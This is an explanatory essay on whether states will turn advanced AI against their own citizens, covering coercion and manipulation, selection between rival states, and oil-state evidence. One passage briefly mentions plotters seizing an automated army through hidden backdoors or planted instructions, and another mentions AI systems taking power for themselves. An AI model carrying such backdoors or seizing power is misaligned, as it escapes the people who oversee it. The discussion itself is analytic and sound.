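# Will states use advanced AI to manipulate or coerce their own citizens?

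## What would it mean for a state to use AI against its own people?

Rulers have always used force and propaganda on their own populations, but they have needed many of those same people to do it: soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to keep records, and workers to pay for everything. That need has given ordinary people some power over their rulers. Some writers argue that labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, would weaken that power, and that rivalry with other states would then push governments to control or exploit citizens they no longer depend on.

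### Coercion, manipulation and mobilisation

Coercion means getting people to comply by force, threat or punishment. Philosophers have argued about the details since Robert Nozick published an essay on the subject in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his account, in which one party coerces another when it tries to stop an action by announcing a bad consequence, and the other believes the threat and holds back at least partly because of it. This covers threatening a protester with prison but not taking the protester away in a van, because the protester then has no choice to make. An older tradition, including Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant, also counts direct force, and any account of what states do has to include it. Nozick's conditions are still useful because they distinguish watching people from coercing them. A camera network that nobody knows about does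 not threaten anyone, but it becomes an instrument of coercion once people learn what happens to those it identifies, or once the police act on the pictures.

Manipulation means steering what people believe or choose by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons. The philosopher Joel Rudinow offered a similar definition in 1978, but there are many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups them by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds problems with each. For instance, defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are done openly. Joseph Raz drew a clear distinction between manipulation and coercion: coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation corrupts how the person chooses among them.

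Mobilisation is a state's effort to direct its people's labour, wealth and loyalty towards a national goal, usually war or catching up with a rival. A state can do this through coercion or manipulation, but also through good pay and honest appeals.

A vaccination campaign can illustrate the differences between persuasion, manipulation and coercion. If a health ministry uses AI to write messages that give accurate risks and benefits, this is persuasion, even when some of the messages are frightening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic warnings about smoking do not obviously manipulate anyone. Selection and framing make the case harder. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die, though both statements are true. Now suppose the ministry's software learns which true sentence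 works on which person, and sends each citizen the one that plays on their particular fears. Every sentence is still accurate, but how good a reason it gives has little to do with who receives it. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggested a workable test, that an influence is manipulative if it has its effect only because the target is unaware of how it works. The campaign passes this test if it would work just as well after the ministry published its targeting rules. If the ministry fines people who refuse the vaccine, that is coercion, however good its messages are.

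A covert network of AI personas is easier to classify. If a government runs thousands of accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and praise its policies, it deceives readers about who is speaking and how many people agree. This is manipulation through trickery, even if every post is true. The apparent agreement also manipulates readers through peer pressure. It is not coercion, because nobody faces a penalty for ignoring the accounts. It would become coercion if the accounts began to warn named dissidents about what could happen to their families.

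Conscription is plainly coercive. The state announces a duty to serve and credibly threatens prison for refusal, without needing to deceive anyone. Conscription is also mobilisation, and many people who would object to the fake accounts would accept a draft in a war of defence. Calling a policy coercive therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to function without some of it. Every state coerces its citizens, if only through tax law. The dispute is over whether AI and rivalry together would lead states to coerce them much more, for purposes they have not accepted and cannot reverse.

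### The argument in four links

The case that they would runs as follows.

1. States compete for military, economic and technological advantage, and fear falling behind.
2. AI makes governments depend less on their people for revenue, soldiers and skilled work.
3. AI makes control cheaper, because machines can watch, sort, persuade and use force where governments once had to hire people.
4. The limits that remain, such as courts, elections and officials who refuse orders, fail to stop them.

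The claim that states compete is standard in the study of international relations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the usual argument that, with no authority above them, states rely on their own strength for security and so try to preserve their power relative to others. History supports at least part of this. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two hundred years of technology adoption, found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more competitors. But this finding is only about adopting technology, and competition that pushes a government to adopt AI does not by itself give it a reason to coerce anyone.

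States' reduced dependence on their citizens and easier control over them usually appear together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), for example, describes states that no longer need human taxpayers or soldiers. An online essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, contrasts this worry with the more familiar one about deepfakes and bots. Fake videos distort information but leave the balance of power roughly where it was. A government that needs far fewer people to run its police, army and economy changes that balance, because fewer people can hurt it by refusing to cooperate.

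Either of these could happen without the other. Suppose AI makes surveillance cheap but never replaces most workers. Governments would then have better tools for familiar kinds of repression, but a general strike would be as dangerous to them as before. Or suppose AI replaces the workers but the state cannot control the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments will end up in this position, because they rule by threatening people and nobody can threaten an autonomous system into confession or compliance. They would face both AI they could not control and growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. This prediction depends on AI being impossible to align with a regime's wishes, which is far from settled. Still, whether AI makes control cheaper depends on the technology as much as on politics.

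Repression could also occur without rivalry between states. A single dominant power, or a treaty that held, would remove most of the competition, but a government without rivals might still find its citizens dispensable and easy to control. Rivalry is necessary only for the claim that rivalry causes repression. Even a country with fierce rivals, idle workers and superb surveillance might not become repressive. Its courts and elections could still work, and its citizens might vote themselves the income from the machines.

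The argument also explains why coercion would be easier and less risky for a government that depends less on its people and can control them more easily, but not why the government would want to coerce them. Rivalry does not easily supply that motive. Competition makes a government want to extract more from its people, but this is worthwhile only if they still have something to give, and labour-replacing AI is supposed to mean that they do not.

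### Neglect, repression and forced mobilisation

Part of the confusion comes from running three predictions together.

Neglect means that a government stops spending on, or protecting, people it does not need. A position paper, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), predicts that a state that raises its money by taxing AI capital rather than workers will lose its incentive to look after citizens. It compares such a state to rentier states, which live mainly on income, such as oil revenue, that few of their citizens help to produce. The paper overstates its case when it describes most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty. That is a poor description of the Gulf monarchies, whose example suggests that a government with little need for its people's taxes may have other reasons to keep them comfortable.

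Repression means that a government stops people from organising, protesting or voting it out. It may target anyone who is a threat, or looks like one, even if they are of no use to it.

Forced mobilisation means that a government makes people work, fight, pay or profess loyalty for a national goal. The people have to be useful to the government, so it cannot neglect and forcibly mobilise the same people at the same time. It can repress them while doing either.

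Each prediction also calls for different evidence. Shrinking budgets for schools and hospitals would point to neglect. Arrests and censorship would point to repression, while conscription, compulsory levies and government assignment of workers to jobs would point to forced mobilisation. Neglect involves neither coercion nor manipulation, so an argument that AI will make governments indifferent to their citizens does not show that it will make them coercive. Neglect may lead to coercion, however, because people who lose their incomes and services tend to protest, and a government then has to decide how to respond.

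A coup by a small group is a separate matter because it changes who controls the state, whereas a government can neglect, repress or mobilise its people with powers it already holds, possibly legally and with a majority in parliament. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how plotters might capture an automated army through hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or cyberattack. It includes among the possible plotters people already in office, who would be staging a "self-coup". This is a borderline case, since a president who uses robot police to cancel an election has carried out a coup, but what the president then does to the population is state coercion.

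AI systems taking power for themselves would differ from all of these, because no human official would be choosing the outcome. When a state uses AI to manipulate or coerce its citizens, the systems may follow every instruction perfectly, and the harm comes from what officials instruct them to do.

### How far AI has replaced labour by late 2026

Labour-replacing AI is still a forecast. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labour market. Employers shed 6,000 jobs where analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the workforce shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, it could hide some fall in demand for labour. But Carl Weinberg, an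 economist Rainey quoted, took the report as a sign that employers were running out of people to hire, and investment in AI was helping to add manufacturing jobs. One month's figures cannot settle which reading is right, but they do show that most people who want work have it, and a government in that position still depends largely on its workers for revenue.

Some forecasters expect much faster change. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to take over AI research soon, which would speed up progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will affect the economy only as quickly as people and organisations change, however fast its capabilities improve.

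These positions conflict less than they seem to. An AI system could outperform every AI researcher before AI has replaced the nurses, electricians and infantry on whom a government relies. Replacing them would also take robots, contracts, new laws and a good deal of persuasion. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly institutions change, governments could for some years have cheap tools for controlling people they still need, since a police force can buy surveillance software long before an economy can do without its workers.

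### Published probability estimates

The best worked-out estimate in this area is for stable totalitarianism, which is much narrower than state coercion. Stable totalitarianism means a regime that enforces the complete subservience of its population and lasts for many millennia, or for ever. Clare (2024) puts the chance of this at below 1% in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

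The calculation covers roughly the next century and multiplies three guesses. Clare gives a 25% chance that future technologies, especially AI, make permanent entrenchment technically possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The product is about 0.3%, which Clare rounds to 1 in 330. Clare presents this as a rough estimate and is unsure of every number in it. David Althaus, who has written on the risks from malevolent leaders, quoted Clare's figure as about 1 in 30,000, roughly ninety times lower. 80,000 Hours updated the article after early feedback, which may explain the gap.

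The estimate would not count a government that used AI to terrorise its citizens for thirty years and then collapsed, or one that used covert personas in every election but left everyone at liberty. Clare describes a scenario in which one large country locks in control over its own population with technology that it copied or stole. But the 5% factor requires a decisive advantage over rivals, and it is not obvious that a government that only wanted to oppress its own people would need one. The estimate also leaves out ordinary autocracy, which already exists in about half of the world's countries according to V-Dem, a research institute cited in the overview.

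Althaus thinks it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control some non-trivial fraction of humanity's future. Clare's low figure depends partly on other countries resisting any bid for permanent rule. Althaus doubts that all of them would, since autocracies often cooperate and together produce roughly 20–25% of world output. That share is a loose guess, and current output is weak evidence about who will hold power in the far future, but the doubt about resistance still seems fair.

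The economist Bryan Caplan, whose figures 80,000 Hours also reports, put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Caplan thus sees the survival of many separate states as the main protection against permanent tyranny, while in the four-link argument the rivalry between those states drives governments to coerce. Both could be right, because a world of many competing states might contain a great deal of coercion without any single regime lasting forever. A figure below 1% for stable totalitarianism therefore cannot be used as an estimate of whether states will turn AI on their own citizens.

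## Does rivalry between states push governments to control their populations?

One theory holds that rivalry makes governments harsher through selection between states, as weaker forms of state lose wars, collapse or copy stronger ones. This process does not require any ruler to be cruel, or even frightened.

### The selection argument

Morgan MacInnes and colleagues set out the theory in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). "Anarchy" here means the absence of any authority above states. The argument has four premises.

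1. People can organise a state in many ways, and these forms of state differ in welfare, meaning how well people live under them, and in competitiveness, meaning how well they hold up against other states.
2. Welfare and competitiveness need not go together. A form of state can be pleasant and weak, or harsh and strong.
3. A state that is much less competitive than its rivals does not keep its form for long.
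4. Technology determines which forms are possible and how competitive each of them is.

When states compete, an invention can make people worse off even though it allows them to build better societies than before. In a line that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes from MacInnes and colleagues, "what is effective becomes mandatory". Suppose AI makes possible both a country where everyone votes and nobody has to work, and a police state whose arsenal grows much faster. The first may be better than any country that exists today, but it won't last long if it can't keep up with the second. The best society that can keep up may be worse than the one people had before AI.

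Their examples go back to ancient metalworking. Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so rulers could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed states to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Armies and inequality surely changed for other reasons too, but the example shows how competition could favour a narrow elite in one period and a broader society in another.

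Farming may be a better example of a change that spread despite being harmful. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the median person's health and welfare probably fell during the long stretch between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Dafoe argues that technology only makes such changes possible, and that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt them. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this kind of claim because, when they study how an invention developed, they find people arguing over it and making choices, often with little idea of where it will lead. Dafoe thinks their methods suit a different question. A king could be free to refuse chariots and still lose his kingdom within fifty years to rivals who adopted them.

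The third premise means little without a definition of competitiveness. If a competitive state is just one that survives, then competitive states survive by definition. The theory needs a separate measure of competitiveness, such as output or military strength, and evidence that states that do badly on it fail or change.

### Why good treatment used to make states stronger

For the last two centuries or so, many of the strongest states have also been among the better places to live. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this will last. He told 80,000 Hours that Western governments have treated people well because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective way to achieve growth. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that once people do almost no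 work, a country could deny them education and democratic rights without losing power. Duvenaud went further, saying that countries that let people participate meaningfully would probably be at a disadvantage.

Being needed is not enough to protect people, since plantation owners needed slaves and treated them appallingly. If Duvenaud is right, people in the West were protected because they produced more when they were free, which was true of engineers and shopkeepers but not, slave owners thought, of cotton pickers.

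Some evidence suggests that freedom has strengthened states mainly by making them rich. Democracies seem to fight worse than other states at the same level of economic development, and the West's conventional military dominance appears to come from its wealth. This supports Duvenaud's worry. A free country might keep its military advantage after automation if free institutions improved armies directly, but machines that can make any country wealthy would remove an advantage that came only from wealth.

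RAND's *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* gives a broader list of national strengths, including shared opportunity and a unified national identity. Shared opportunity helps because people who can work, advance and express ideas contribute more to the nation's power, and labour-replacing AI would reduce that contribution. But a government might want a united population long after it stopped needing workers, and it could pursue unity through propaganda as well as fair treatment. RAND's examples of the benefits of unity include Meiji Japan, which was not a liberal democracy.

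### How AI could reverse the outcome

A small example shows what the selection argument requires. Suppose a free state has a power of 10, and a controlled state, which watches its people closely and silences opposition, has a power of 8. A state survives only if it has at least 90% of the power of the strongest state. The controlled state would need a power of at least 9, so it does not survive.

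Now suppose AI adds 2 to the free state's power and 6 to the controlled state's. This time the free state fails, even though it is stronger than before, because it has 12 and needs 12.6.

| Situation | Free state | Controlled state | Power needed to survive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 8 | 9 | Controlled state fails |
| AI adds 2 and 6 | 12 | 14 | 12.6 | Free state fails |
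| AI adds 2 and 4 | 12 | 12 | 10.8 | Both survive |

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows when each state would survive. If the free state gains 2, it fails only if the controlled state gains more than about 5.3, over two and a half times as much. If the controlled state gains between 2.8 and 5.3, both survive. A moderate advantage for controlled states would therefore let dictatorships last longer without ending free countries.

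The result depends just as much on the 90% threshold. At 80%, the free state would need only 11.2 after AI arrived, so its 12 would be enough. The controlled state would have survived from the start.

The example also leaves out states that combine features of both kinds. The free state could copy one useful thing from its rival, such as a secret weapons laboratory, and keep its courts and elections. If that raised its power from 12 to 13, it would survive. Selection favours whatever makes states powerful, so it would spread censorship or mass surveillance only if those were the source of the extra power.

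### Could control make AI more useful to a state?

Someone who thinks the controlled state would gain three times as much from AI needs to explain why. One possible reason is that a government that can ignore objectors may be quicker to build the power stations, chip factories and data centres that advanced AI needs. But free states also have compulsory purchase and emergency planning laws, and a country that expects AI to make it rich can afford to compensate people generously. Forcing some landowners to sell is coercion, but it gives a government no reason to monitor everyone else.

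A controlled state could also keep its AI programme secret more easily, because it need not worry about newspapers or hostile parliamentary committees. This might matter a great deal for a new weapon. But secrecy also hides failures from the people in charge. Officials who fear punishment report good results, and a project that nobody may criticise can go wrong for years. AI that inspected the work directly might reveal some of these failures, which would reduce the free state's advantage in finding them.

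Duvenaud himself thinks opposition from citizens would push governments to control them. If people's only income is a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, the main way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay their group more. Many people would become something like full-time activists. Politics would become more unstable, and a government that left its citizens with real power would face constant pressure from whichever group was winning at the time.

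This argument is more persuasive than the point about construction, because the pressure comes from the loss of work itself, but it still seems hasty. Pensioners in many democracies already live largely on money from the state and vote in large numbers. They have often benefited from this without making those countries ungovernable. A whole population of claimants might behave differently, but it is hard to see why a government would have to repress them to keep building weapons. It could instead set the payment by a formula that is difficult to change.

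Dai (2019) gave a more technical reason in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, concluding that the most efficient way to organise an economy would be to have a single AGI control all resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Large organisations are inefficient partly because their members want different things and do not always tell one another the truth. Copies of a single AGI would have the same values, or nearly the same, so they could ask each other for any information they needed. An AGI that controlled the economy in this way could be loyal to one person.

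If that is right, centralisation makes a state both stronger and easier for one person to control. But a central AGI could run the factories well without censoring anyone, and an elected government could own it. Dai's argument explains why power might concentrate, but it doesn't show how those who held it would treat everyone else.

### What happens to a country that falls behind?

Dai and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated the third premise in the comments under Dai's post. Shah found the argument about scale compelling for AGI that follows its overseer's intentions, but he was less convinced that the advantages of scale would overcome the laws and institutions that limit concentrated power. Dai thought that countries restrain monopolies partly because monopolies make them less efficient than their rivals, and that AGI would reverse this pressure. Shah thought that domestic politics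 explained most of these restraints, though he said he would be "surprised but not shocked" to learn that competition between countries did.

Dai replied with the example of the Soviet Union. When its planned economy looked as if it might outperform the West, many people in the West wanted to adopt central planning. Dai argued that if one country put everything under a single AGI, others would find it hard to resist doing the same in the long run. He admitted that the example was also a warning against using theory to predict the future, since the theory in favour of planning had been wrong.

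Shah agreed that military competition would create such pressure. He asked what countries would compete on without it, and what would make the less efficient ones vanish. Voters might throw out governments that delivered less growth, but he found that possibility much less alarming because governments would then be competing to please voters.

Dai answered that inefficient countries would survive but lose resources and bargaining power, and would eventually have little say in how humanity, or its AI, used the rest of the universe. Shah objected that this prospect could influence governments only if they thought through the long-term implications of AI, found this argument and were confident enough to act on it. Nothing would remove the governments that ignored it, so there would be no process like natural selection. Dai then accepted that he had oversimplified and put more weight on nearer-term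 pressures: leaders who already wanted to centralise power, competition for diplomatic influence and prestige, and war. If some countries resisted centralisation and fell far behind, he thought it reasonable to ignore them, because they would have little effect on the future.

Shah is more convincing about the mechanism. Dai began by claiming that other countries would find it hard to resist centralising, and ended closer to claiming that countries that resisted would not matter much. The difference is large for the people who live in those countries, because a free country is still free when its share of world output shrinks.

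The selection argument is much stronger if AI causes explosive growth than if it spreads gradually, because countries could fall behind much faster. Dai quoted Carl Shulman, who had written that economies run by emulated human brains might double in size within weeks. At that speed, a modest advantage could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power, and perhaps allow it to disarm the others. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months, the first is eight times as large after six months. Today's differences in growth take decades to produce a gap that large, which gives the slower country time to find allies, build a deterrent or change its policy.

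### The record of selection between states

Some form of selection among types of political organisation has clearly happened. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explained how the sovereign territorial state, with one authority inside fixed borders, prevailed over alternatives such as leagues of trading cities. Part of its advantage was economic. Its rulers standardised weights and measures and made their economies more rational in other ways, and these changes accompanied a greater capacity to wage war.

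Spruyt's history supports the theory only in part. The territorial state won out and was more centralised than its rivals, but standardising weights is very different from running a secret police, and it helped merchants as well as the treasury. Selection among such different kinds of organisation is also weak evidence about whether a democracy or a dictatorship will do better once both are territorial states.

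Small premodern states with democratic features, most famously some Greek cities, tended to lose those features as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states. Anyone who extrapolated from this record a thousand years ago would have failed to predict the later rise of democracy, which is a reason to distrust extrapolation, whether toward more democracy or less.

Few countries have disappeared since 1945, although about half of those on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, according to Tanisha Fazal, the political scientist who wrote *State Death* (2007). Fazal attributed much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States in particular supported. The states most at risk had been buffers between two rivals. If geography had that much influence on which states survived, their domestic institutions probably mattered less than the selection argument suggests.

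Liechtenstein, San Marino and Tuvalu survive with a tiny fraction of the power of the strongest state. In the worked example, the threshold for them would be close to zero. But their safety depends on how stronger countries behave, and a norm that protects weak states may not outlast the states that enforce it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a large state may still try to conquer a neighbour, and Ukraine's survival has owed much to its own army and to foreign weapons. Nobody knows whether automated armies would make conquest easier or defence easier.

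States can also copy one another without any of them collapsing. *Technological Change and the International System* found that policies to promote new technology were related to concern about rising international competition, so governments do look ahead to some extent. That partly answers Shah's point that the pressure would work only if leaders thought about the future. But a country can copy its rival's technology without copying its policing. The Soviet Union, the most famous recent loser of a long rivalry, was by far the more coercive side, and it collapsed without a war against its main competitor.

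### Do external threats make governments more repressive?

The selection argument covers long periods and whole systems of states. Political scientists have also asked whether individual governments concentrate power when they face a foreign threat, and the evidence on that question is better.

Douglas Gibler has argued that the effect of a foreign threat on domestic politics depends on the type of threat. Most people worry about losing their homes to an invading army, but may not worry about a dispute over distant trade. Under threat of invasion, opposition parties have strong reasons to support the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader can use that support to remove veto points, the places in a political system where someone can block a policy change. Gibler defined serious threats as challenges to a state's home territory and measured centralisation by a fall in the number of people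 or bodies with a veto. He found that leaders of territorially threatened states become powerful at home and often oversee highly centralised institutions. Pakistan fits the pattern, and India is a rare exception.

Karreth, Tir and Gibler, in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, apply the same idea to democracies that stop being democratic. They argue that a territorial threat, even if fighting has not begun, encourages countries to concentrate authority in the executive and maintain large land armies. Both give a leader more power at home and weaken democratic institutions.

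This is the best support for the claim that rivalry itself makes governments more controlling. Rulers don't have to gain economically from repression, because the public's fear of invasion gives them an opportunity to centralise power. But the causation could partly run the other way, since autocrats may pick more fights over territory or find it harder to settle borders. Centralisation also doesn't always involve repression. A president may be able to pass a budget without the senate and still not arrest any opponents. And a race in AI research, unlike the threat of losing a province, might frighten officials while most voters barely think about it. In that case, the surge in public support that Gibler describes would not appear.

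The theory's account of armies is also hard to apply to AI. Large land armies give leaders power at home partly by putting many armed people under their command. An automated army would need fewer people, and whether it made a leader more secure would depend on who controlled it.

Other research casts doubt on rivalry as the main cause of centralisation. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that international competition made rulers need more money for war, so they extracted more from their people. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* questions that mechanism, because leaders have reasons to maximise their resources even without a foreign competitor, and they also have rivals at home. In that analysis, competition produces larger but more decentralised empires in low-density systems of states, and larger and more centralised states in high-density systems, provided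 that independence is valuable. Competition speeds up centralisation only where governments already have reasons to prefer ruling people directly.

For AI, this suggests that rivalry would strengthen an existing tendency. Software that can watch and administer a population cheaply would give a government more reason to rule directly, without local elites or large bureaucracies. Foreign competition might then speed up the move to direct rule. A government with nothing to gain from direct rule would not have a reason to adopt it just because a rival had a better model.

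Competition can also lead a state to demand less of its people. *State Capacity* used data on 374 battles to study how Europe's military revolution changed what won wars, and found that money became increasingly important. More homogeneous states responded by greatly increasing their ability to collect revenue. But as competition intensified, weaker states fell further behind and invested less in collecting taxes, and their tax burden declined. A government with no realistic hope of catching up may give up the race, and for most countries that could be the sensible response to competition between the United States and China over AI.

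Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones tested explanations of repression in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression* (2014). Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a factor had a statistically significant association with human rights violations. In a large dataset, a factor can pass that test but barely help predict which governments will repress. Hill and Jones used cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and then checks its predictions on the rest, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Few of the factors in the literature improved the predictions much. Certain features of a country's legal system and some economic and demographic factors did well.

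Democracy predicted some kinds of repression much better than others, which Hill and Jones explained by noting that measures of democracy and repression partly overlap. If a country's score on a democracy index drops when it bans opposition parties, the index will seem to predict political restrictions because those restrictions are already part of the score.

These results don't rule out an effect of foreign rivalry, which may work slowly, through the institutions that did predict repression. For example, a territorial threat could weaken the courts over twenty years, and the threat would then show little effect in a model that also included the courts. But the results do suggest that conditions inside a country are the first thing to look at when predicting whether its government will abuse its people next year, since two governments with the same rival can behave very differently.

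### Would a state without rivals coerce less?

If rivalry is an important cause of coercion, a government with no serious rivals should coerce less. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a rough test. From the 1630s it was largely closed to the outside world, and it fought no major foreign war for more than two centuries. The shogunate still made groups of households answer for one another's conduct and required people to register at Buddhist temples to prove that they were not Christians. Fear of European influence was part of the original reason for persecuting Christians, so the test is imperfect. But rulers fear rebellion and heresy as well as each other, and these controls lasted for generations without anything like a modern arms race.

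The selection argument leaves open whether a government without rivals would treat its citizens well. Competition eliminates forms of state that are too weak to survive it. If competition ended, people could choose a pleasant society that would once have lost to a harsher neighbour. But a government could also keep its society miserable and inefficient, because no stronger state would defeat it, and its citizens would have no richer country to compare theirs with and nowhere to flee.

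Caplan's guesses reflect this second danger, since he puts the probability of totalitarian world government much higher if only one country remains. If he is right, ending rivalry by ending separate states would be a very risky way to reduce coercion.

How a single world government comes about also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how one country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined and effectively act as a world government. Without competitors, and with AI to help entrench its rules, its constitution might last for an extremely long time. If the selection argument is right about which states would win an AI race, the race could leave the harshest competitor in charge, and its harsh rule would then persist because it had no rivals.

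Governments can also reduce rivalry while remaining separate. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this.

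An incident channel could make an accidental war less likely. If Gibler is right about the effects of threat, a calmer relationship might also give leaders fewer opportunities to concentrate power in the name of national defence. But neither government has announced any commitment about how it will use AI on its own people, and keeping AI under "human control" does not limit what officials may tell it to do.

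## Would an AI-driven economy free governments from depending on citizens?

Conditions inside a country seem to explain repression better than its foreign rivalries do. One such condition is how much the government needs its people, and AI that replaces human labour could change that more than any earlier technology has.

### What governments need people for

People influence their governments deliberately when they vote, protest or go to court. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they also influence them without trying, because a government cannot function unless people work, pay taxes and staff its offices. Kulveit and his co-authors suspect that this unintended influence may matter even more than elections. It is easy to overlook because every government so far has depended on its citizens in this way.

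Governments depend on citizens most clearly for taxes. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national output for more than a century, so a government that wants more revenue has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and productive. If AI did most of the work, the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and the government would have to tax those owners instead.

Soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and administrators can resist more quietly. A clerk who thinks a deportation order is unjust can keep asking for more documents until the deadline passes. AI systems could do the work of soldiers and administrators around the clock, and if the government really controlled them, they would not take bribes, build up rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens might welcome some of these changes, such as no longer having to pay bribes.

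Kulveit and his co-authors worry that taxing AI to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, would make people more dependent on the government and the government less dependent on them. Someone who pays $10,000 a year in tax can join with others and threaten to withhold it. If that person instead lives on $20,000 a year from the government, they have nothing to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop the payments.

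This account of bargaining power is plausible, but democracies also support people other than pensioners without needing their work. Rich democracies spend large sums on people with severe disabilities, and hardly anyone defends this as an investment. Voters want it, partly out of sympathy and partly because they may need the same help one day. So economic dependence can't be the only thing that makes governments behave decently. It is less clear whether votes and sympathy would be enough if governments needed almost nobody's work and hardly anyone had economic power to back up a vote.

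### The comparison with oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison with rentier states in *Defining the Intelligence Curse* (2025). Economists speak of a "resource curse" when countries with valuable natural resources end up poorer or worse governed than their neighbours, and Drago and Laine expect AI to create a similar "intelligence curse". They argue that even if parents always prefer human teachers, a government that earns its money from AI would no longer have a financial reason to fund schools.

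Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine think the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenue looks more like this. The indicator is crude, given how differently Norway and Saudi Arabia treat their citizens.

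They also expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to drill, keep the accounts and guard the palace, but AI could take over all of these jobs. Oil will also run out or lose its value one day, which gives even an absolute monarch some reason to train people for other work, whereas AI would keep improving.

The example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is weak evidence that governments neglect their people because they can live comfortably without them. The country is among the poorest in the world despite having an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, which shows that valuable resources do not guarantee prosperity. But the government earns nothing from minerals that are still in the ground, and the country has suffered decades of conflict.

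### Does oil keep dictators in power?

The statistical evidence on oil and democracy is better than such examples, though political scientists have argued about it for 25 years. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test whether reliance on oil predicted less democracy five years later. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and events that affected every country in a given year.

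It did, and a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits rentier state theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them, while a mine or an oil field can fund a government with few workers.

Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Controlling for government spending, which rulers can use to buy off opposition, reduced it by 7%, and controlling for military spending by 6%. Most of the effect therefore remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years, which counts against the view that taxation gradually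 leads citizens to demand a say.

The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross calculated that if a country of twenty million people discovered a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, it would lose 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. The countries that lead in AI are mostly rich, but their wealth may not protect them from a similar effect of AI. One explanation for why rich countries tend to be democratic is that their people's education and specialised skills give them bargaining power. If that is right, AI could take away that power by making the skills worthless.

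The most serious weakness in Ross's paper is that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. He reports this in a footnote. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a comparison between them may pick up any of those differences. Comparing Saudi Arabia before and after it had oil money rules out differences that never change.

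In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and found that increases in reliance on resources were not associated with authoritarian government. In many of their tests, resources seemed to make countries more democratic.

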